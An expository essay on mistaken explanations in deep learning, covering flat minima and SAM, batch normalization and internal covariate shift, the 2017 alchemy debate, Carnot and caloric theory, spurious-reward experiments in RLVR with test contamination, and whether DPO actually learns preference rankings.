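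A network with biases can use one hidden unit for each training example and output 0 for every other input. Such a network is wrong on all but 100 of roughly a billion possible inputs, yet it is as flat as any network that fits the data can be. With biases, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, but generalized much worse. With layer normalization, SAM found a network that had learned the rule, even though equally flat memorizing networks exist. Since flatness cannot distinguish the two kinds of network, Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must also work in some other way.

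### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The main recent defence of flatness uses grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and starts to generalize only much later. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) measured relative flatness, which combines curvature with the size of the weights so that rescaling a neuron doesn't change it. Networks became flatter by this measure just as they began to generalize. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions, generalization came later in image classifiers and language models, including some that do not normally show a delay. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary".

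Han and colleagues' penalty used an upper bound on relative flatness instead of relative flatness itself. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound can change while the predictions stay the same. For example, a classifier that scores two classes 3 and 1 gives them the same probabilities as one that scores them 8 and 6. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts the scores in this way and can make the bound arbitrarily large. The penalty can therefore change the weights of two classifiers with identical predictions differently. In Opazo's long runs on CIFAR-10, interventions of this kind still suppressed generalization substantially, but the evidence for a delay specifically after memorization was less consistent.

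Harwani (2026) ran the corresponding substitution test in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, training small transformers on addition that wraps around at 97 or 113. With 97, for example, 90 + 20 is 13. SAM without weight decay produced the flattest solutions, but none of its 180 runs generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, some of which also used SAM, 99% generalized, although their solutions were sharper. Adding SAM to weight decay let models generalize after as little as a quarter of the passes through the data. Each SAM step needs two gradient calculations, so this reduced computation by at most about half.

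Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In one of Harwani's settings, networks that generalized through weight decay had about 26 times the maximum curvature of networks trained without regularization, which only memorized. By Han and colleagues' measure, the generalizing networks were about five times flatter than the memorizing ones. Both figures are averages over runs that varied widely. Relative flatness may therefore still be necessary for generalization, but flatness isn't sufficient, because the networks trained with SAM were flat and still memorized.

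Other work from 2025 also weakens the general claim. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is convex. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that the usual explanation ignores dataset size, even though deep learning works well only on large datasets. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports that image classifiers trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often ended in sharper minima than unregularized ones, and sometimes generalized better. SAM has meanwhile spread to language models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) adds it to RLVR and still presents flatter minima as the goal.

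## How the wrong explanations arose, helped and survived

### The alchemy speech

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award, a prize for an older paper of lasting influence, at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Batch normalization was a main example. Rahimi asked whether the audience wanted to know what internal covariate shift is, see evidence that batch normalization reduces it, and understand why reducing it would speed up training. Researchers had little to offer on any of these points at the time.

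The word "alchemy" was less insulting than it sounded. Rahimi and Recht (2017) explain in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they meant a way of working that produces practical results. Rahimi had panicked on stage and skipped a sentence saying that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice". The reputation of alchemy itself has also improved, and Quanta Magazine (2021) describes it as a useful and perhaps necessary precursor of modern chemistry.

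Rahimi and Recht used "rigor" mainly to mean better experiments, in which researchers vary one thing at a time instead of trying changes until a benchmark score rises. Two examples from their own speech show the value of this. In the first, they had cited a training failure after a small change in number rounding as a sign that gradient descent is fragile. A colleague then traced the failure to a software bug. The change had rounded Adam's *β*₂ from 0.999 to 1, which kept *v* at zero and made the update divide by zero. In the second, gradient descent did not settle at a minimum of a small two-layer network. Another colleague suspected the problem's extreme condition number of 10²⁰, a measure of how unevenly scaled the problem is. Rahimi and Recht lowered it to 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

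They also pointed out that people adjust their networks until the usual optimizers can train them, so a faster optimizer may give worse results on new data. Similarly, after 2015 researchers designed many networks with batch normalization in place and kept the ones that trained well. If such a network fails without normalization, the failure may result as much from how people chose the network as from what normalization does.

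### Devices that came before their theories

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, objected strongly in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, warning that the demand for theory had already done damage once. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so nobody could guarantee that training would succeed. Researchers neglected them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. LeCun compares this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This is a strong argument against waiting for explanations, since researchers would have gone without batch normalization for years if they had refused to use it until someone explained it correctly.

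But Rahimi and Recht had not proposed waiting. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agrees that alchemical approaches speed the field up and says mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. LeCun's reading was understandable, because the speech had appealed to a "rigor police" of named colleagues, and Rahimi and Recht admit that the phrase backfired.

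LeCun also used historical examples to argue that useful devices have almost always come before the theory of how they work. Some of these examples hold up better than others.

| Device | Theory that LeCun places after it | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope (1608) | Optics | Lens-making, and studies of refraction since antiquity |
| Steam engine (1712) | Thermodynamics | Experiments on air pressure and vacuums |
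| Airplane (1903) | Aerodynamics | Measurements of lift on model wings |
| Radio (1890s) | Information theory | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | Computer science | Turing's 1936 theory of computation |

The steam engine is LeCun's best example, because engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot analysed their efficiency in 1824. Radio is a poor example because Maxwell's theory predicted the waves, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory before anyone sent a message with them. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes the AI researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert making a similar objection, that engineering of this kind historically rested on natural science.

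The airplane example supports Rahimi's argument at least as well as LeCun's. The Wright brothers had no adequate theory of lift. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and compared model wings of different shapes. These were the kind of simple, controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht were asking for.

Using techniques before there is a theory to explain them can also do serious harm. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. In that period, people trusted many ciphers that others could break.

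All of LeCun's examples concern a missing theory. They show that engineers can work without one for a long time, but they don't justify publishing a guess as an established explanation.

### Speculation in the form of explanation

In July 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made that narrower complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. Their first example is internal covariate shift. The 2015 paper seems to state technical facts about changes in the distribution of activations, but it never specifies how to measure those changes. Other researchers then repeated the idea as settled. One paper that Lipton and Steinhardt quote calls it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to optimize. The borrowed term even began to displace the original, and by 2018 a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalization paper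 first.

Lipton and Steinhardt criticize their own work too. Steinhardt had written that high dimensionality gives an attacker more room, without measuring the effect in an experiment. They also criticize the Adam paper for including a convergence theorem that was perhaps unnecessary in an applied paper about non-convex problems. The theorem's proof also contains an error. They praise the dropout paper for confining its speculation about sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". That praise is a little generous, because the paper says elsewhere that breaking up co-adaptations is probably the main reason for dropout's success, and its evidence is pictures of weights.

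The best objection to Lipton and Steinhardt's standards is that they could slow research down. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the 2012 paper behind the breakthrough on ImageNet introduced several techniques without testing them separately, and that some later turned out to be unnecessary. The results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting to test each technique might not have been worth it. But Lipton and Steinhardt answer that in many cases meeting the standards takes only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing.

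Limited compute was not much of an excuse for omitting the noise experiment that later undermined the 2015 explanation of batch normalization, since it needed far less training than Ioffe and Szegedy's own experiments on ImageNet. They could also have called the explanation a conjecture without running any more experiments.

*Dive into Deep Learning*, which Lipton co-wrote, defends Ioffe and Szegedy on the grounds that thousands of other claims are just as vague, and suggests that internal covariate shift became the standard example because so many readers recognize it. This is fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, whose paper attracted criticism partly because it was so successful. But the existence of thousands of equally vague claims supports Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about the field.

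### What the covariate-shift idea contributed

The covariate-shift idea guided the invention of batch normalization. Practitioners already knew that a network trains faster when its input data have mean 0 and variance 1. The idea suggested normalizing the inputs to later layers in the same way, and repeating this throughout training because those inputs keep changing. In the paper's abstract, Ioffe and Szegedy present normalization as their solution to the problem of changing inputs.

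However, the evidence they started from already pointed to another explanation. Normalizing the input data speeds up training even though those data never shift. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues had attributed this to the shape of the loss, which is steep in some directions and flat in others when inputs are badly scaled. The same reasoning applies to hidden layers and requires no shift. In 2012, Tapani Raiko, Harri Valpola and LeCun used a related argument, about the Fisher information matrix, to justify centring the outputs of hidden units. The better explanation could therefore have led to batch normalization too, but it had not done so in 17 years, so the false idea may well have prompted the invention.

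Some later methods were also meant to reduce internal covariate shift. *Normalization Propagation* describes its method in the subtitle as a way to remove it. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalization in 2016 partly to reduce covariate shift by fixing the mean and variance within a layer, and it became a standard part of transformers. Weight normalization came instead from an argument about making the optimization problem better scaled, and group normalization from the poor performance of batch normalization with small batches.

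These successes do not show that internal covariate shift was a good guide. Researchers remember the methods that worked, and nobody has counted the failed, unpublished attempts to reduce the shift. A false idea can help if it leads people to try something useful, because they then keep what works in experiments. The theory behind the Wasserstein GAN likewise failed to describe its training but led to a useful limit on the discriminator.

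Better-supported explanations can also lead to inventions. De and Smith derived SkipInit, a single multiplier on each residual branch, from their account of how normalization shrinks those branches. Someone who believed that normalization works by stabilizing distributions would have had little reason to try it.

### Carnot's theorem and the caloric theory

In physics, Carnot derived a correct result from a false theory. He accepted the caloric theory, in which heat is an indestructible fluid that drives an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water drives a mill wheel. From this he argued that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one (an engine that can also run backwards) working between the same two temperatures.

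Suppose a reversible engine gets 40 joules of work from every 100 joules of heat it takes from the hot body, and a rival gets 50. Forty of the rival's joules can run the reversible engine backwards, which returns 100 joules of heat to the hot body and leaves 10 joules of work over. If heat is indestructible, no heat has moved overall, so this work has come from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible.

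In fact, the reversible engine turns 40 of its 100 joules of heat into work and passes only 60 to the cold body. The leftover ten joules of work therefore come from the cold body's heat. Conservation of energy allows that, so Carnot's proof fails. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson proved the theorem without assuming that heat is an indestructible fluid. They used a new principle, the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out such a combination of engines.

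*A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Larry Laudan, lists caloric, phlogiston and the ether among theories that were successful but false. Laudan was arguing against the view that a theory's success is good evidence that its central terms refer to real things. Defenders of that view have replied that success supports only the parts of a theory that were needed to produce that success. Their reply resembles a blocking test, in which one removes an assumption and sees which results remain.

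Internal covariate shift deserves less credit than caloric theory. Carnot used caloric theory to derive a limit on the efficiency of all heat engines, and the theory was exact enough to be tested by measuring the heat entering and leaving an engine. Ioffe and Szegedy's account did not predict how much faster a network would train or specify how to measure the shift. Laudan warned against inferring a theory's truth even from successful predictions, and an algorithm's success is weaker evidence still when many rival explanations would also predict it.

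### Textbooks and prizes

The old explanation still appears in recent books. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, says that without batch normalization, later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", and that a stable distribution allows much higher learning rates. In the preface, Birchfield describes using Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, to distil the book from AI-written course notes. A model trained on years of tutorials might easily reproduce the account most common in them, though this is only a guess about one passage. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, also from 2026, gives internal covariate shift its own subsection under normalization.

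Other teaching material now mentions the dispute. For example, the IEEE's reference page on batch normalization gives the 2015 account and then adds that it "has been contested". These few examples show that both versions are in circulation, but not how common each is.

In 2025, two major conferences gave their test-of-time awards to the Adam and batch normalization papers. ICLR (2025) honoured Adam for its influence, citing faster training, more stable convergence and its status as the default optimizer. The citation repeats the 2014 description of learning rates adjusted for each parameter and does not mention the faulty proof. That is reasonable for a prize that rewards impact, but a paper can therefore win without anyone settling why its method works.

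ICML gave its award to Ioffe and Szegedy in July 2025, and Ioffe marked it with a talk titled "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". The blogger kyscg watched the talk and writes in *BatchNorm ten years on* that Ioffe turned, about halfway through, to the later research on why batch normalization works. An AI-written review of the talk says that Ioffe was honest about the error in the covariate-shift explanation and adopted Santurkar and colleagues' account of a smoother loss. The talk's title makes a concession plausible, but a machine-written summary is poor evidence of what Ioffe conceded. In the same notes, kyscg still writes that normalizing every layer reduces internal covariate shift.

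### Why nothing forced a correction

Engineers could judge batch normalization by how much faster their networks trained, so they did not need the right explanation for it. They added the same layer whatever they believed about internal covariate shift, and it sped up training either way. According to kyscg, Ioffe recalled that training Inception had taken a month, that batch normalization cut this to 15 days, and that higher learning rates cut it further to three days.

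Publication also rewarded strong results more than explanations. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári complained that a paper is easier to publish if it beats a benchmark than if it explains how a method works (relayed by Bownds, 2018, in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*). Lipton and Steinhardt describe an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". They add that when there is only one round of review, reviewers may feel bound to accept a flawed paper with strong results, because rejecting it would not guarantee that anyone fixed the flaws.

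Researchers could ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Most users of batch normalization relied only on the algorithm. Inventors of new normalization methods sometimes drew ideas from the explanation, but they judged those ideas by accuracy and training speed, so a wrong explanation could go unnoticed. To expose the error, Santurkar and colleagues had to train a normalized network with deliberately unstable inputs, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only wanted to classify images.

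## Reinforcement learning when the reward carries no information

A post-training experiment closely resembles the noise experiment on batch normalization. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the automatic check in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) with a coin flip, and one model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 points. Researchers continue to disagree about why.

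### Sampling, scoring and updating

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Policy-gradient training adjusts these probabilities by trial and error:

1. The model generates several answers to one question, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
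3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. A gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The updated model generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The most popular version for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also divides by the standard deviation *σ* of the group's rewards:

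*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i* and *r̄* is the group average. The update follows the average of *A*ᵢ ∇log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*), where *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability of answer *y*ᵢ to question *x*. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. Every token in an answer shares its advantage, so the update reinforces a right answer's faulty steps along with its sound ones. If all four rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

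The natural explanation for RLVR's success is that the rewards distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the model learns from the difference. The mediator is the information about correctness in the reward. (Training on human preferences can use the same procedure with a different source of rewards.)

### An earlier warning about clipping

Generating answers is slow, so algorithms often take several gradient steps on each batch of them. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the answers, and a large change can ruin it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the 2017 method on which GRPO builds, discourages large changes by clipping. It maximizes the average of

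min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

where *ρ* is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and clip moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. Suppose *ε* = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.5. If its advantage is positive, the gradient raises the probability until it passes 0.6, then drops to zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient drops to zero below 0.4.

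Many researchers believed that clipping was why PPO outperformed trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older method that limits policy changes with an explicit constraint. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues noticed that PPO's standard code also differed from TRPO in nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaled rewards and a falling learning rate. They trained simulated robots to move, with and without these additions, and recorded the average reward.

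| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with similar additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The additions helped both algorithms on every task, usually by more than switching from one algorithm to the other did. Removing clipping made no clear difference on Humanoid but lowered performance by about 6% on Hopper and 13% on Walker2d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO with and without clipping as indistinguishable, which overstates the result. Clipping seems to help a little, but it doesn't explain most of PPO's lead.

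Measurements also showed that *ρ* regularly exceeded its clipping limit during training. The first step on each batch starts from *ρ* = 1, where clipping has no effect, so that step can move the policy well past the limit. The gradient for that action is then zero, so it does not move the policy back.

### Rewards from a coin flip

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics that much RLVR research relied on at the time. It started with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They trained separate copies with different rewards:

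| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin flip blocks information about correctness while the model still generates answers, receives rewards and updates its parameters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this block is complete, because if the rewards are independent of the answers, changing the answer key doesn't change the probability of any possible training run. Blocking this information reduced the 29.1-point gain by only 7.7 points, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't require it. This doesn't show that correct rewards work mostly in the same way, since another mechanism may take over when they are absent.

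A reward for incorrect answers can still carry some information about sound reasoning. Shao and colleagues took these answers from the model's most common mistakes, and many were close to the correct ones, so a largely sound solution could still earn the reward.

Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO compares answers within a group, so if most of the answers rewarded by the coin flip were right, most of the penalized ones were too. The training therefore can't have worked by rewarding mostly right answers.

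The effect also depended on the model. Random rewards given with other probabilities, even one in a thousand, eventually helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random and incorrect rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than all these models, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others, even for Qwen. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

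### Habits that clipping might amplify

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before RLVR, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. If accuracy on each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, nearly half the actual gain.

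Shao and colleagues then made every answer begin with a promise to use Python, which raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so using Python helps only a model that is good at it. When answers containing Python could not earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for incorrect answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Using code is therefore only one way to raise the score, and they mention less repetition as another.

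It is still unclear why random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits. A coin flip gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping prevents this. With *ε* = 0.2, a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token with probability 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Common tokens therefore have more room to rise, which strengthens the model's habits.

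In the main comparison by Shao and colleagues, random rewards produced a large gain only with clipping. But when they repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, some runs improved substantially. In 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work. By the February 2026 revision, they presented clipping as the explanation in their abstract and added that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect better capabilities.

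### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test questions (contamination). They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

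Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems they had generated at random, each with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined performance.

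This is strong evidence that the results on MATH-500 do not carry over to new problems, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. The new problems had long decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were close. Writing code may also help less with bare arithmetic than with word problems.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 may also have come from an unfairly low starting score. Qwen's base model did much worse when Wu and colleagues put questions in the official chat format, which it had not been trained on. Much of the apparent improvement from RLVR only returned the model to the level it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores and raise a similar concern.

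In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Qwen had memorized answers. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. Llama assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues then copied activations from a model trained on spurious rewards into the original model. The results suggested that recall of a stored answer begins in layers 18 to 20 and that later layers adapt to the recalled signal. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in this circuit raised or lowered accuracy on contaminated tests.

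These interventions are better evidence than the measurements of certainty, but Yan and colleagues assume part of what they set out to show. They treat every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, though the model may have solved some of them by other means. They attribute the model's small gains on LiveMathBench to better formatting, because it improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

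Contamination can explain where the right answers came from, but not why random rewards would make the model produce them more often. Wu and colleagues used the clipping argument to explain that step, because memorized answers already have high probabilities. If the clipping argument is wrong, their account also needs a different explanation for that step.

### Training without clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping and sometimes fell in runs with it, which is hard to explain if clipping causes the gain.

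They also calculate that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and contributed at least 17 times less to the training objective than the unclipped part. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part is random and mostly cancels out over time. Over 300 steps, random pushes of size 17 typically add up to about 17 × √300, or 294, while pushes of size 1 that always point the same way add up to 300.

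Another possible explanation was entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Some researchers had found that lowering entropy, which makes a model more confident, improved its reasoning. Under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve either way, so greater confidence isn't necessary for improvement. It isn't sufficient either, since Qwen made little progress when Chen and colleagues trained it on harder problems.

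Their own explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. In a group of 16 answers of which *n* are right, random rewards reduce the right answers' advantage by an average of *n*(16 − *n*)/16 units compared with correct rewards. The reduction is 4 units when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. At every level of accuracy, the average reduction equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would give, so random rewards neither encourage nor discourage right answers on average. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for accurate models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

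Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before exploding gradients ruined the model. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The result is weak evidence against contamination, though, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and its teacher.

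### Random reward as a probe

Mao and colleagues provide better evidence that random rewards can help without memorized answers. They took copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at many points in its pretraining, and trained them on arithmetic word problems generated for the experiment. Shortly after OLMo-2 began a later phase of training on more carefully selected data, random rewards raised its accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

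The effect was unreliable. Across the 12 copies from this later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. The highest scores also exaggerate the effect, because picking the best run by its test score uses the information about correctness that the coin flip was meant to remove.

In another experiment, two copies of OLMo-2, one from just before the change of data and one from just after, were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. On one set of answers, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. On the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many of the sampled answers are right. That number was the same for both copies, so the explanation can't account for the difference, which means something in the model itself also matters.

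The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues report that Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Qwen2.5-Math, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Random rewards helped when the training prompts were about mathematics. When the prompts were ordinary conversations, random rewards brought little improvement on one mathematics test and a decline on another.

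Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out a skill that a model has but rarely uses, and they propose using such rewards to detect these skills. They leave the exact mechanism open. Random updates may change the model's behaviour in random directions, and a model with a hidden skill may have more room to improve than to get worse. This would fit the large differences between runs, but it is only a guess.

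The latest evidence counts against any single explanation. Random rewards can improve a model even without clipping. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it can't easily explain OLMo-2's gains on newly generated problems. Depending on the model, random rewards seem to bring out memorized answers, a habit of writing code, a better answer format or arithmetic skill. In each case, the model had learned these things before training with random rewards began.

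### Where correct rewards make the difference

The natural explanation of RLVR is much better supported on problems that a model cannot have memorized. At the end of its main pretraining phase, OLMo-2 solved only 2.5% of Mao and colleagues' problems. Training from that point with correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and training with random rewards raised it by an average of 4.3. Replacing correct rewards with random ones thus eliminated about 95% of the gain, compared with about a quarter of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. A model can learn a great deal from correct rewards, but Qwen's higher score on MATH-500 was poor evidence that it had.

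Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families and comparing them with random rewards. A random-reward run takes about as much compute as the run it checks, and it shows how much the score rises when the reward carries no information about which answers are right.

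## Preference training and the idea that a model learns preferences

Automatic checks can grade arithmetic but can't judge whether an explanation is helpful or a refusal is tactful, so developers have people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They then train the model on these choices. The usual explanation is that this training teaches the model to rank answers as people do, giving preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones, and that this ranking leads it to produce answers people like better.

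### From comparisons to a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by training a reward model, a network that gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The scores should predict people's choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(*y*₊ preferred to *y*₋) = *σ*(*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

If two answers score 2 and 1, for example, people should choose the first about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model *π* to maximize

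average *r*(*y*) − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

The KL divergence measures how far *π* has moved from a reference model *π*₀, usually the same model before this stage of training. A larger *β* keeps the two closer together.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) has three steps:

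1. The policy that maximizes the objective is *π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*.
3. *Z* is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

Putting the difference into the reward model's loss, −log *σ*(*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)), gives a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

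*L* = −log *σ*(*β* log(*π*(*y*₊)/*π*₀(*y*₊)) − *β* log(*π*(*y*₋)/*π*₀(*y*₋)))

Suppose *β* = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected one 8%. The table shows three possible results of training.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 8% | 0.693 |
| Preferred doubles, rejected halves | 2% | 4% | 0.626 |
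| Both fall | 0.5% | 1% | 0.626 |
| Both become equally likely | 3% | 3% | 0.595 |

The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's. It can therefore fall while the model still ranks the rejected answer higher, and even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. When both answers become less likely, probability moves to other answers, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

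### How often models rank the preferred answer higher

In theory, DPO should correct most rankings. If a share *a* of people prefer the first answer, perfect training multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by (*a*/(1 − *a*)) raised to the power 1/*β*. With *a* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, that factor is about 58. In the example, where the preferred answer starts at an 8-to-1 disadvantage, this would make it about seven times as likely as the other.

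Trained models come nowhere near this. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these, four models scored 53% or 54% after a correction for the length of the answers. With typical settings of *β*, perfect training would have brought three of them to 97% or 98% and the fourth to 73%. (Without the correction they scored 40% to 42%, but longer answers have lower probabilities, and people tend to prefer longer answers.)

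In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the point where the loss on held-out pairs was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the model widened the gap between the two responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

Ranking accuracy was also only weakly connected to the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers the model's answer to another model's. The two rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that training had by then moved the model so far from its reference model that it wrote worse text in general.

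A defender can object that ranking accuracy is the wrong measure, because DPO's loss compares each probability with its value in the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) accordingly defines accuracy as how often the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the other than it was in the reference model. By this definition, training succeeds if the preferred answer goes from 1% to 2% while the other goes from 8% to 4%. This fits the mathematics better but gives up the usual explanation that the model learns preferences, since a model can improve on every pair and still rank most of them wrongly. Chen and colleagues prefer the stricter measure because a model writes its answers using its own probabilities, not their ratios to the reference model's. But even the relative probability of two given answers is a poor guide to what the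 model will write, as it may hardly ever write either of them.

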